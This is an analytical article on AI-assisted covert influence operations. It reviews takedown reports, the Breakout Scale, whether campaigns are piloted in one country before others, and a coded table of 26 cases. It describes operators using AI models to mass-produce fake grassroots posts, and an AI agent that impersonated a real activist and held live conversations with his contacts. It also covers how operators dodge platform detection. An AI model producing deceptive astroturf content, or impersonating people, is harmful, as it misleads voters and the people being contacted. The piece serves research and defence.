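# Where AI-enabled influence operations surface first, and what early warning would require

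## Influence operations, takedown reports and the use of AI

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Such operations are run by governments, domestic political operators, exile movements and advertising firms that sell the service, a trade researchers call influence-for-hire. The practice is older than the internet, but since 2023 many operators have used generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, for part of the work.

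Most public knowledge of these campaigns comes from takedown reports, in which an AI company or social media platform describes an operation it found and removed. A common claim is that operators try out campaigns in particular countries or languages before spreading them more widely. Much of the evidence for and against this claim comes from these reports, and each reporting company sees only part of an operation.

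### Where the boundary lies

An influence operation differs from other persuasion because it deceives people about the speaker. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, defines covert operations as attempts to shift opinion or a political outcome by people who conceal their identity or intentions. The message may be accurate, and the topic may be one that people sincerely care about. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), China-linked operators covertly joined the American argument over data centres and drew on existing worries about energy prices.

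Unlike influence operations, ordinary propaganda is open about who is speaking, as when a state broadcaster airs its government's line under its own name. Honest campaigning can be just as partisan and repetitive, but a party or candidate signs it. Spammers often use the same fake accounts as influence operators, but their goal is money.

Reports define influence operations differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires an intent to manipulate but treats concealment as typical, not essential, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its nine cases therefore include editors who worked for Russian state outlets such as Sputnik. The outlets' ownership is public, but the editors passed Russian claims through chains of outlets until the claims looked independently confirmed. *Trends in Foreign Influence Efforts* (2019) counted only content that posed as a product of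 the target country, and left out one operation in Estonia because the material was not meant to look Estonian. Lists of cases based on such different definitions will not match, and neither will totals drawn from them.

Two terms recur in the literature. Meta, which owns Facebook, bans "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. The European Union uses "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) for manipulative influence activity by foreign states or their proxies. This term excludes purely domestic campaigns.

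### Who reports, and what they can observe

AI companies are the newest publishers of takedown reports. OpenAI issued its first report on influence operations in May 2024, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, and Anthropic followed in 2025. These companies catch operators early, while the operators are still choosing targets, writing doctrine or drafting posts, but they cannot directly see what happens after the content goes live. To find that out, Anthropic relies on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports.

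Social media platforms, by contrast, can examine accounts and the spread of posts, but usually only after the material is in circulation. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI both caught the Tel Aviv marketing firm Stoic. Meta found the fake accounts, which posed as Jewish students and African-Americans, among others, while OpenAI found the operators generating the comments and invented biographies.

Governments can add intelligence that no company holds, and they can name a sponsor. For example, the US Treasury tied the Russian network Doppelganger, which imitates real news sites, to the Kremlin. But governments publish less of the underlying evidence, and Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, had to rely on unnamed people familiar with US intelligence for the official view of the 2026 campaign. American monitoring has also shrunk. In *Researchers Say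 Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in the introduction to their interview that Washington may have dismantled much of its capacity. The EU's diplomatic service publishes regular reports on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI).

Independent researchers and journalists work mainly from public posts, leaked documents and local contacts. Their leads can help companies find related activity in their own records. Anthropic found the account behind a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary network.

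Each AI company's logs cover only its own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese operator had used more than one AI model, and *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes Russian use of Chinese models, which leaves no trace at OpenAI or Anthropic. The published record is also selective, because Anthropic reports the cases it considers most notable and novel, not a sample. *On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020) observed that understanding of the field came largely from social media companies' data. AI companies now provide data too, but it has its own gaps, so a country's absence from the record may mean only that nobody looked there.

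Detection delay is the time between an operation's start and its discovery, and publication can come much later still. One French advertising agency, LKM Company, registered the domains for its fake news sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic described the sites publicly in September 2026. Ordering campaigns by publication date could easily put them in the wrong sequence.

### What operators use AI for

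Translation was among the first uses of AI in influence operations. In 2024 Doppelganger's operators used ChatGPT to translate Russian articles into English and French. Rewriting became just as important. LKM Company used Claude to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant for about 70 sites posing as news outlets, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters. Many of the accounts that promoted the sites had AI-generated profile photographs.

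Operators also fake voices and faces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that a Russian group circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. People who worked for the media arm of the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition movement, animated AI-made avatars, made them speak Persian and presented them as ordinary Iranians.

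Much of the work in influence operations is out of public view. An Istanbul technology company used Claude's coding tool to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts on X, with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. Such paperwork gives investigators the operators' own account of their aims, which posts rarely provide.

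Some operators now let AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, run with little supervision. The MEK-linked group shared one agent whose memory files held banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection. When instructed, it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and conducted live political conversations with his contacts. In Bangladesh, a lone operator wrote a program that had Claude produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. People still chose the political line in both cases.

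### A small campaign in Kenya

GTG-54004 is one of the smallest cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's name for people it catches misusing AI. A single operator gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for exactly 50 posts at a time that would read like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Sometimes the operator supplied 50 drafts and asked Claude only to make them sound more human. In several sessions, Claude included a button that copied all the posts at once, ready for use on the fake accounts.

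Many of the posts used hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE and praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election, and attacked the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

The same person, under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", used the same workflow and a word-for-word identical template for Kenyan retail brands. In one job, the operator split a promotional broadcast into seemingly personal tweets and put a link in every fifth one. By the definitions above, the retail work is deceptive advertising and the political work is an influence operation. Anthropic connects this to a familiar trade in Kenya, in which agencies pay local influencers to promote a message.

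OpenAI noticed a repeat offender on its own platform and tipped off Anthropic, which investigated and removed the account. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, thought it plausible that the campaign was aligned with the ruling coalition, and never identified the organisation responsible. It put the campaign in the lowest category of reach because the posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. A coming election and an existing marketing business explain the campaign well enough, and nothing in the case suggests it was a rehearsal for use abroad.

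### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rated the Kenyan campaign on a six-step scale that Ben Nimmo published in 2020. OpenAI, where Nimmo later led investigations, also uses the scale. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* presents it as a tool for researchers to compare operations in real time, using evidence that others can check. The lower steps depend on how many platforms and communities the content reaches, and the upper steps depend on who repeats it or acts on it.

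| Category | What it takes | A case with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan posts |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM Company's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The pro-opposition videos in Bangladesh |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | The radio operation in the Central African Republic |
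| Five | Prominent people, such as celebrities or candidates, amplify it | OpenAI's "Dark Clark" case |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the content calls for violence | None of these cases |

Dark Clark, the Russian operation whose members wrote many internal reports, is an example of a highly rated operation. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned of an imminent state of emergency and a cut in La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government denied the claims. Johnson cites such denials and fact-checks by news organisations as signs that the group had reached mainstream audiences.

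A high category does not mean that anyone changed their mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) states that analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that assessing influence requires measuring those changes against what people would probably have done anyway. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark earned a Category Four by placing almost 100 articles by invented journalists in roughly a dozen outlets, yet the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The Central African rating is weak for a different reason. The Wagner Group created the radio station at the centre of that operation, so part of its reach came from owning a transmitter rather than winning over independent editors.

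Ratings can also become outdated. In October 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation, "Stop News", in Category Three, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI (2025) returned to the operation, its main "Newstop Africa" account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets.

The scale barely registers some harms. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that seek mass attention but fits poorly where operators build relationships with individuals. The MEK-linked case supports this. Its Category Two rating reflects distribution through the movement's own media and amplifier accounts, and does not account for the contacts who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

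### How many people these campaigns reach

Most reported operations reached few real people. None of the five in OpenAI's first report rose above Category Two, according to The Decoder, and some of the little genuine engagement they got came from users who called the posts fake. Nimmo said at the time that AI had solved the operators' problem of producing content but not the harder problem of distributing it. The 2026 reports mostly fit that description. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout in the data centre campaign. Anthropic saw little or no authentic engagement with most of the content it discovered. Of the eight cases it rated, one was a One, three were Twos, three were Threes and one was a Four.

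Part of this pattern arises because AI companies sometimes remove operators before they have built an audience, so a low rating may mean that a campaign was interrupted, not that it failed. For early warning, this means that a campaign's category alone is not enough to tell whether an obscure campaign is an abandoned effort, a local job like the Kenyan one, or the start of something larger.

The first clear exceptions came in October 2026, when OpenAI rated Dark Clark a Five and the Iranian articles a Four. AI explains little of that success. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, describes how the Russian operatives impersonated officials, tricked schools into holding events and planted stories in legitimate media. Their front organisation employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working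 for Russians. These old methods supplied the distribution that most AI-assisted campaigns lack.

Influence campaigns have newer ways to reach people that don't depend on a social media following. Researchers at Clemson University tracked false stories about Ukraine's president, invented by the Russian campaign Storm-1516, from social media into Google searches. In November 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* described how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that AI raises the quantity and quality of campaigns but notes that it remains uncertain whether they change opinion. Still, many low impact ratings are based on follower and view counts, which don't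 include people who read a false story in a chatbot's answer.

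## What it would mean for a campaign to be piloted

A pilot is a campaign's first run in one place, by operators who intend to learn from it and then redeploy elsewhere. That intention is hard to establish because operators often carry a method, story, tool or network from one country to another, whether or not the first use was a test. This reuse is called playbook transfer. Pilots and other reuse look alike in takedown reports, since in both cases something appears in one country and later in another. The usual argument that a campaign was piloted is that it "surfaced first" somewhere, but that phrase can refer to several different dates and kinds of place.

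### Five dates

Operators build an operation before they launch it. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten phases. Work in the earliest phases, such as acquiring email accounts, registering websites and adding profile pictures to fake accounts, can all happen before anything is posted. The launch is the first attempt to reach the intended audience. The operation becomes visible when an outsider could first notice it, which on an open platform is usually the same moment. It becomes visible later if the operators use private messaging groups or, as Doppelganger did, restrict fake news sites to readers in the target country. Discovery happens when somebody recognises the activity as an influence operation, and publication when they make that finding public.

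The dates when a campaign is planned, begins to spread and is publicly reported can be months apart. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign's hashtag was spreading in small quantities by the end of that month. OpenAI was counting views on the campaign's videos by 28 November, and it published the case in February 2026. Either October or February is a defensible date for when the campaign surfaced.

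Investigators estimate most of these dates from traces, which can make the dates too early or too late. Accounts and pages may be older than the operation that uses them. "Kenya Watchtower", a Facebook Page in a Russian campaign aimed at Africa, began as "Farmtown5", so its creation date could put the operation's start too early. Posts may vanish when a platform bans the account, as Goodwin and Jackson (2022) point out in *Global Perspectives on Influence Operations Investigations*, so the earliest surviving post may be well after the first one. *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations*, by Jackson and Smith, includes an essay on how the research group Doublethink Lab traced Covid-19 falsehoods from China into Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The group listed as an explicit assumption that it had found the original source.

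### Origin, target, language and platform

"Where" is as ambiguous as "first". OpenAI banned a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its members very likely worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places. Most of them prompted ChatGPT in Russian, and the network posted the results in Argentinian Spanish on Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets. The target was Argentina, but sorting cases by language would group this one with campaigns against Spain, and sorting by who managed the pages might place it in Uruguay. Operators also lie about their origin. The International Burke Institute, which Russian ChatGPT accounts promoted in 2026, presents itself as an expert community in Israel.

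Published tallies often use only one of these attributes. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol, 2024) counts 22 states behind the networks that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2022, and 48 behind those that Meta took down. It leaves out Albania, where Meta had removed accounts, because exiled Iranians ran those accounts rather than the Albanian government. That rule is sound for studying governments, but a list of sponsors cannot show which country operators targeted first.

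Shared languages also make a pilot harder to identify. Investigators told Goodwin and Jackson that information spreads quickly among Spanish speakers in North and South America. If a false story reaches Mexico in May and Spanish-speaking Texans in June, readers may have spread it without anyone launching it a second time.

### Four premises

The claim that a campaign was piloted has four premises: operators choose a place because it suits a test, they measure what happens there, the same operators then redeploy elsewhere, and the gap between the two launches is long enough for someone to act.

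The best evidence that operators chose a place for testing would be an internal document, written before launch, that describes the campaign as a trial and defines success. A comparison of candidate countries would also help, as would a campaign that ended on a fixed date regardless of local events. Such documents are easier to obtain now that operators ask chatbots to polish their paperwork, as OpenAI found again in June 2026. So far, the paperwork can just as easily be evidence against a pilot. The Takaichi plan followed her criticism of human rights in Inner Mongolia. Most of it exploited Japanese quarrels over immigration, living costs and the far right, and nothing in it treated Japan as practice for another country.

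Measurement alone is weak evidence of a pilot, because operators measure routinely. DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0020*, "Trial Content", an entry in an open catalogue of influence techniques, covers repeated tests such as comparing how much engagement two headlines get. Operators also collect figures to report to a boss. The contractor in Pakistan who worked on the Rudnev campaign had orders to make each fake account post 20 times a day and to send daily progress updates. Those figures measure effort, not how Argentinians responded. Better evidence would be a result that changed a decision about another country, such as a note that one slogan drew replies and should be used in the next language.

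Some tests have nothing to do with countries. Nimmo and Hutchins treat testing platform defences as its own phase, in which operators post variations of the same message to see which ones the platform catches. An operator might run these tests in a poorly moderated language, but would then learn little about the filters in a well-moderated one.

Investigators need more than a resemblance between campaigns to establish that the same operators moved from one to the next. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, sort the evidence into technical traces (such as domain records, shared servers and payment wallets), behaviour and context. A single match can be coincidence, so they look for several that support the same conclusion. Money often gives the strongest link, but outsiders rarely get to see it. Behaviour alone is rarely enough, and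 Debunk.org's guide, *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, warns that two unrelated operations can use the same techniques.

Even when the same accounts are used in two places, the first use may not have been a pilot. In Jackson and Smith's collection, Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes Twitter accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support and suddenly switched to Chinese posts about the Hong Kong protests. The institute hypothesized that someone acting for the Chinese government had bought them on the influence-for-hire market. On that reading, the accounts' earlier use in Indonesia was commercial, not a test of a political campaign.

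The opposite error is to miss a redeployment that did happen. Nimmo and Hutchins treat an operation as new once it has changed most of the ways it acquires and disguises its assets. They count a 2020 effort in Ghana as new, although the people behind it had earlier worked with Russia's Internet Research Agency, the original troll farm. The rule is practical for enforcement, but an operator who tested in one country and rebuilt everything for the next would be counted as two operations. Anyone testing the pilot claim therefore has to track the people, contractors and funders behind operations rather than rely on the names investigators give them.

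Investigators can check the gap between launches by comparing the dates of the first posts in both countries. The gap limits the lead time, which is the time a country has between receiving a warning and the campaign's arrival. If the second launch comes 60 days after the first, and investigators need 60 days to find and report the first, the lead time is zero. The first campaign's results cannot have shaped much of the second if the operators had finished their websites for the second country before any of those results came in.

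### Rival explanations

The same sequence of countries can arise without any pilot, because the sponsor may want something in the first country. The content then makes sense even if nothing follows elsewhere, as with the small campaign praising Kenya's energy minister that Anthropic exposed. Elise Thomas, another contributor to Jackson and Smith's collection, tells investigators to actively look for evidence that would disprove their hypothesis. For a supposed pilot, that means first checking whether the sponsor's aims in that country explain the campaign.

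Election timing is harder to rule out as the reason a campaign appears in one country before another. If one country votes in September and another in November, campaigns will tend to appear in that order, and Smith and colleagues report that content frequently coincides with elections, summits and military movements. If each launch falls the same number of weeks before the vote, the election calendar is enough to explain the order. But an operator who wanted to rehearse for the November election would sensibly pick a country that voted in September. Only the operators' own documents, or content that served no purpose in the September vote, could show whether the first campaign was a rehearsal.

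When operators work for paying clients, the order in which they target countries follows the order of their contracts. Two campaigns may then share staff and templates while serving different buyers. Reusing a playbook without having planned a test is closer to a pilot, because the operators learn something and reuse it. In a pilot, however, they plan the redeployment before the results come in, whereas in an unplanned transfer someone, possibly from a different group, notices a success and copies it.

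An unplanned transfer is nearly as useful for early warning as a pilot. If campaigns regularly reach one country some months after another, watching the earlier one helps, even if the operators didn't plan the sequence. But where to look depends on why campaigns arrive in that order. If elections drive the order, the country to watch is the next one to vote, and if contracts do, it is the vendor's next customer. If operators were deliberately testing, there would be particular test sites to watch, though operators could move their tests once they knew someone was watching.

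The remaining rival explanation, uneven detection, requires no decision by operators. Goodwin and Jackson drew on discussions with more than seventy investigators and other specialists, who described platform safety staff as very unevenly spread across the world. Mugurtay and colleagues stress that the companies have discretion over when, where and whom to target. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025) notes that most research on multilingual detection concerns English, Russian and Chinese. This unevenness can have a large effect on the order in which operations are detected.

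### How detection can reverse the order

Suppose an operation starts in country A on day 0 and the same operators start one in country B on day 60. Few investigators work in A's language, so detection takes 300 days there and only 90 in B. Whoever finds a campaign publishes at once.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Day 0 | Day 60 |
| Detection delay | 300 days | 90 days |
| Appears in the public record | Day 300 | Day 150 |

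Anyone reading the reports in order would conclude that the operators began in B and reached A 150 days later. The interval in the record equals the true gap plus B's delay minus A's delay, which here is 60 + 90 − 300 = −150 days. The negative sign means the order is reversed. This happens whenever A's delay exceeds B's by more than the true gap, so short gaps are the easiest to get wrong. Long delays alone do not reverse the order, because if detection took 300 days in both countries, the record would correctly show A first, by 60 days. Slow publication can also hide the gap. If a company found both campaigns and held them for one report on day 330, they would look simultaneous.

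Something similar may have happened with Iran and Russia. Russian interference in the 2016 US election still shapes how people picture these campaigns, but Iran's operations on Western social media began before Russia's, according to *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, a retrospective on the Russian operation Secondary Infektion.

Investigators can later correct the order by going back to the first posts in each country, but that comes too late to serve as a warning. In the example, news from A arrives 240 days after the launch in B, so it doesn't help B. To give B even 30 days' notice, someone would have to find and report the campaign in A by day 30.

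An AI company might manage that. In a passage carried by CyberScoop, Nimmo and his co-author Flossman explained that operators mostly used OpenAI's models after acquiring email and social media accounts but before posting anything. Suppose a campaign launches in country A on day 0 and in country B on day 60. The operators use one company's model to prepare each campaign 20 days before launch, and the company needs 30 days to notice in either country. It finds the work on A on day 10 and the work on B on day 70, so it detects the campaigns in the order they launched and with the same 60-day gap. The discovery on day 10 gives B 50 days' warning.

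That result depends on the operators using the same product in both countries. Suppose instead that the campaign in B launches on day 0 and the one in A on day 60. The team in B runs a model on its own computers, so only the platforms can find its campaign, which they do on day 90. The team in A uses the AI company's model and gets caught on day 70. The record then shows A, the poorly watched country, first, so A looks like a testing ground even though it was the second target. An AI company's data can therefore create the pattern that the pilot claim predicts.

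Early bans also remove evidence that a campaign was a pilot. If the company bans the operators on day 10 and they give up, the second launch never happens, and the pilot looks like a failed local campaign in the record. Some operators continue without the tool, as apparently happened after ChatGPT refused to help plan the attack on Takaichi.

### Two hard cases

Some campaigns begin at home and later turn abroad. One of Secondary Infektion's early fake personas wrote in Russian and, from the start of 2014, targeted Russian opposition figures. Ukraine became a target later, according to *Early Experiments with Personas*. Over the following year the operation added personas in other languages, including English and German. The operation clearly redeployed abroad, and its operators also experimented, trying several formats of fake account before settling on accounts they used once and dropped.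 But they were testing the account format, and the Russian opposition was a target in its own right, so without a document showing otherwise this is playbook transfer rather than a pilot. A record limited to foreign information manipulation and interference, the EU's category, would start with Ukraine and miss the domestic phase.

*Laboratories at Home and Abroad*, a student dissertation published by E-International Relations, argues that Russian operators test stories on Russians before using them against neighbouring countries. It reasons that the stories and methods are similar, that administrative ties connect the two activities, and that testing would be sensible, but it does not claim to have proved it. Similar stories and shared administration support the idea that the same people work at home and abroad, but they are no evidence of a test, because a state broadcaster that put out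 one line for both Russians and Russian speakers next door would leave the same pattern.

A vendor's demonstration is the other case that is hard to classify. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients and edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches. A proposal that reaches no audience is not a pilot, because it produces no results to learn from.

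A vendor that runs a small live campaign for a prospective buyer comes closer to piloting, since it will measure the response and hopes to repeat the work elsewhere. But it measures to impress the buyer, and it may choose the country only because it already has accounts there. The demonstration becomes a pilot if the vendor would change or drop the method after a poor result. A revised second version would be better evidence of that than view counts. The sales documents may be more useful to other countries than the demonstration, because they can include places that no campaign has reached yet. The Rybar user's prompts covered the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi, Cameroon and Madagascar.

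## What the public record shows by country and language

Between June 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described 26 influence operations that had used their models. Sorting these cases by target and language shows where campaigns have been discovered. It would also show where operators prefer to work, but only if the companies detected campaigns about equally well everywhere, and the cases contain several signs that they don't.

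Seventeen of the cases come from six OpenAI reports and nine from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The count leaves out both companies' earlier reports and the takedowns that Meta and Google publish.

### Coding the cases

A case is anything the company presented as a single influence operation. The count excludes scams, hacking and surveillance, even where they involve fake accounts. For example, it excludes a surveillance vendor in Anthropic's report that had prepared more than 255 synthetic social media accounts.

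Origin means the country whose government, firms or residents ran the operation, regardless of where its staff worked. The operation around the Central African radio station therefore counts as Russian, although its organiser worked in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic.

The target is the audience or institution that the operators wanted to sway, whatever their front organisation claimed to be about. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Dark Clark's fake research centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation among Latin Americans, so the target is Latin America. A case counts once in each region it targeted, and plans without published content don't count. "Africa" below means sub-Saharan Africa, "Middle East" includes North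 Africa and Sudan, "East Asia" includes Southeast Asia, and Turkey belongs to Europe.

A case is domestic if the operators and their audience share a country, and mixed if the operators also addressed people elsewhere. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, but Taiwan, which governs itself, does not. The exiled Iranian movement MEK counts as mixed because it addressed Iranians inside and outside Iran.

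The language counts cover the languages in which operators produced content, where a report names them. English is inferred for Uncle Spam, whose fake accounts posed as American veterans, and for No Bell, whose articles ran on news sites in countries such as South Africa and Ghana. Seven cases have no language code. One is LKM Company, for which Anthropic gives only a total of about 20 languages. Another is Dark Clark, whose known targets were Spanish-speaking countries, so the Spanish total is probably one too low.

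The Breakout category is the company's own rating, without qualifiers such as "low end". OpenAI's nicknames identify most of its cases.

| Report | Case | Origin | Target regions | Languages | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Sneer Review | China | East Asia, South Asia, US | Chinese, English, Urdu | Foreign | 3 |
| | High Five | Philippines | East Asia | English, Tagalog | Domestic | 2 |
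| | VAGue Focus | China | Europe, US | English | Foreign | 2 |
| | Helgoland Bite | Russia | Europe | German | Foreign | 2 |
| | Uncle Spam | China | US | English | Foreign | 2 |
| | Storm-2035 | Iran | Europe, Latin America, US | English, Spanish | Foreign | 1 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Stop News | Russia | Africa, Europe | English, French | Foreign | 2 |
| | Nine-emdash Line | China | East Asia, US | Chinese, English | Mixed | 2 |
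| OpenAI, February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries | Latin America | Spanish | Mixed | 4 |
| | No Bell | Russia | Africa | English | Foreign | 4 |
| | Fish Food | Russia | Unclear | English, Russian, Spanish | Foreign | 3 |
| | "Cyber special operations" | China | East Asia, US | Chinese, English, Japanese | Mixed | None |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | US | Chinese, English | Foreign | 1 |
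| | Tech and Tariffs | China | East Asia, Europe, US | Chinese, English, Italian, Japanese | Foreign | 1 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Europe, US | English, German | Foreign | 3 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Latin America | Not coded | Foreign | 5 |
| | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Unclear | Not coded | Foreign | 4 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Central African radio | Russia | Africa | Not coded | Foreign | 4 |
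| | LKM Company | France | Africa, Europe, Latin America, US | Not coded | Mixed | 2 |
| | Malaysian election platform | Turkey | East Asia | Not coded | Foreign | 2 |
| | Russian state-media editors | Russia | Africa, Europe, Latin America | English, Russian, Spanish | Foreign | None |
| | Iranian propaganda institutions | Iran | Middle East | Arabic, English, Malay, Persian, Spanish, Urdu | Mixed | 3 |
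| | Bangladeshi fake news videos | Bangladesh | South Asia | Bengali | Domestic | 3 |
| | MEK-linked network | Exile movement | Middle East | Persian | Mixed | 2 |
| | Kenyan posts | Kenya | Africa | Not coded | Domestic | 1 |
| | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates | Europe, Middle East | Not coded | Foreign | 3 |

Some of these choices could reasonably have gone the other way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a single rating, Category One, which the table applies to both of the Chinese clusters it describes. Fish Food, the content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar, counts as foreign because the accounts that hid their connection to Rybar commented in English, although Rybar's main channel is in Russian. The target of Bogus Bylines is unclear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence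 ops busted* (2026) mentions seven invented Western journalists and more posts after the US-Iran war began, but neither detail shows which country's readers the operators were targeting.

Anthropic also groups more activity into each case than OpenAI does. It counts four accounts working for Russian state media as one case and three Iranian institutions as another. Counting each account and institution separately would raise the total from 26 to 31, Russia's count from eight to 11, and Iran's from three to five.

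| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Origin: Russia | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Origin: China | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Origin: Iran | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Origin: elsewhere, several countries or exile | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Audience: foreign | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Audience: mixed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Audience: domestic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Category One | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Category Two | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Category Three | 3 | 3 | 6 |
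| Category Four | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Category Five | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No rating | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Targets and reach

All seven Chinese cases come from OpenAI, and China accounts for the largest share of OpenAI's cases. Anthropic lists none among its influence operations, although the surveillance section of the same report describes several groups aligned with the Chinese state.

| Target region | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Highest category |
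|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Europe | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Africa | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| East Asia | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Latin America | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle East | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| South Asia | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These totals add up to more than 26 because many operations had several targets. The United States leads with ten cases, mostly because all seven Chinese operations aimed some of their content at Americans or at dissidents in the country. Only one of the eight Russian operations clearly targeted the United States, while four targeted Europe and four targeted Africa. But the 26 cases miss some Russia-linked activity in American politics, such as the video about James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas.

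The operations that spread furthest mostly targeted places outside the United States and Europe. Of the five that reached Category Four or Five, two targeted Africa, two targeted Latin America, and the fifth, Bogus Bylines, has no clear target. None of the ten operations aimed at the United States went above Category Three. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. OpenAI had already rated Trolling Stone and No Bell low-end Fours in February 2026 because news sites in Argentina and Africa had carried their articles, though both did poorly on social media.

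Some news outlets in Africa and Latin America published articles from invented authors, and the Wagner Group had built a radio station in the Central African Republic. This is a simpler explanation for the pattern than the pilot claim, that operators perfect their methods in those regions. Uneven detection could also produce the pattern. If investigators in a poorly watched region notice only the campaigns that have already grown, the cases they report will have higher ratings than the ones they miss.

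### Languages

| Language | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Chinese, including Cantonese | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Spanish | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| German | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japanese | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Persian | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Urdu | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Arabic, Bengali, French, Italian, Malay and Tagalog, one each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

English appears in 15 of the 19 cases that have a language code. Some of that reflects American targets, but operators also wrote in English for readers in the Philippines, Pakistan and South Africa, so a tally by language can't replace a tally by country. A monitor of English posts alone would catch part of Sneer Review but miss its Urdu comments smearing a Pakistani activist.

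No language native to Africa appears by name in the reports, although six operations targeted the region. Operators there may prefer English and French, or the companies may notice less of what people write in Swahili or Hausa. The reports don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

The regional and language totals don't show the order in which campaigns began, and publication dates are a poor guide to it. OpenAI and Anthropic published the International Burke Institute and Malaysian cases about a month apart, but the operators had registered the websites 15 months apart.

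### How the count compares with other records

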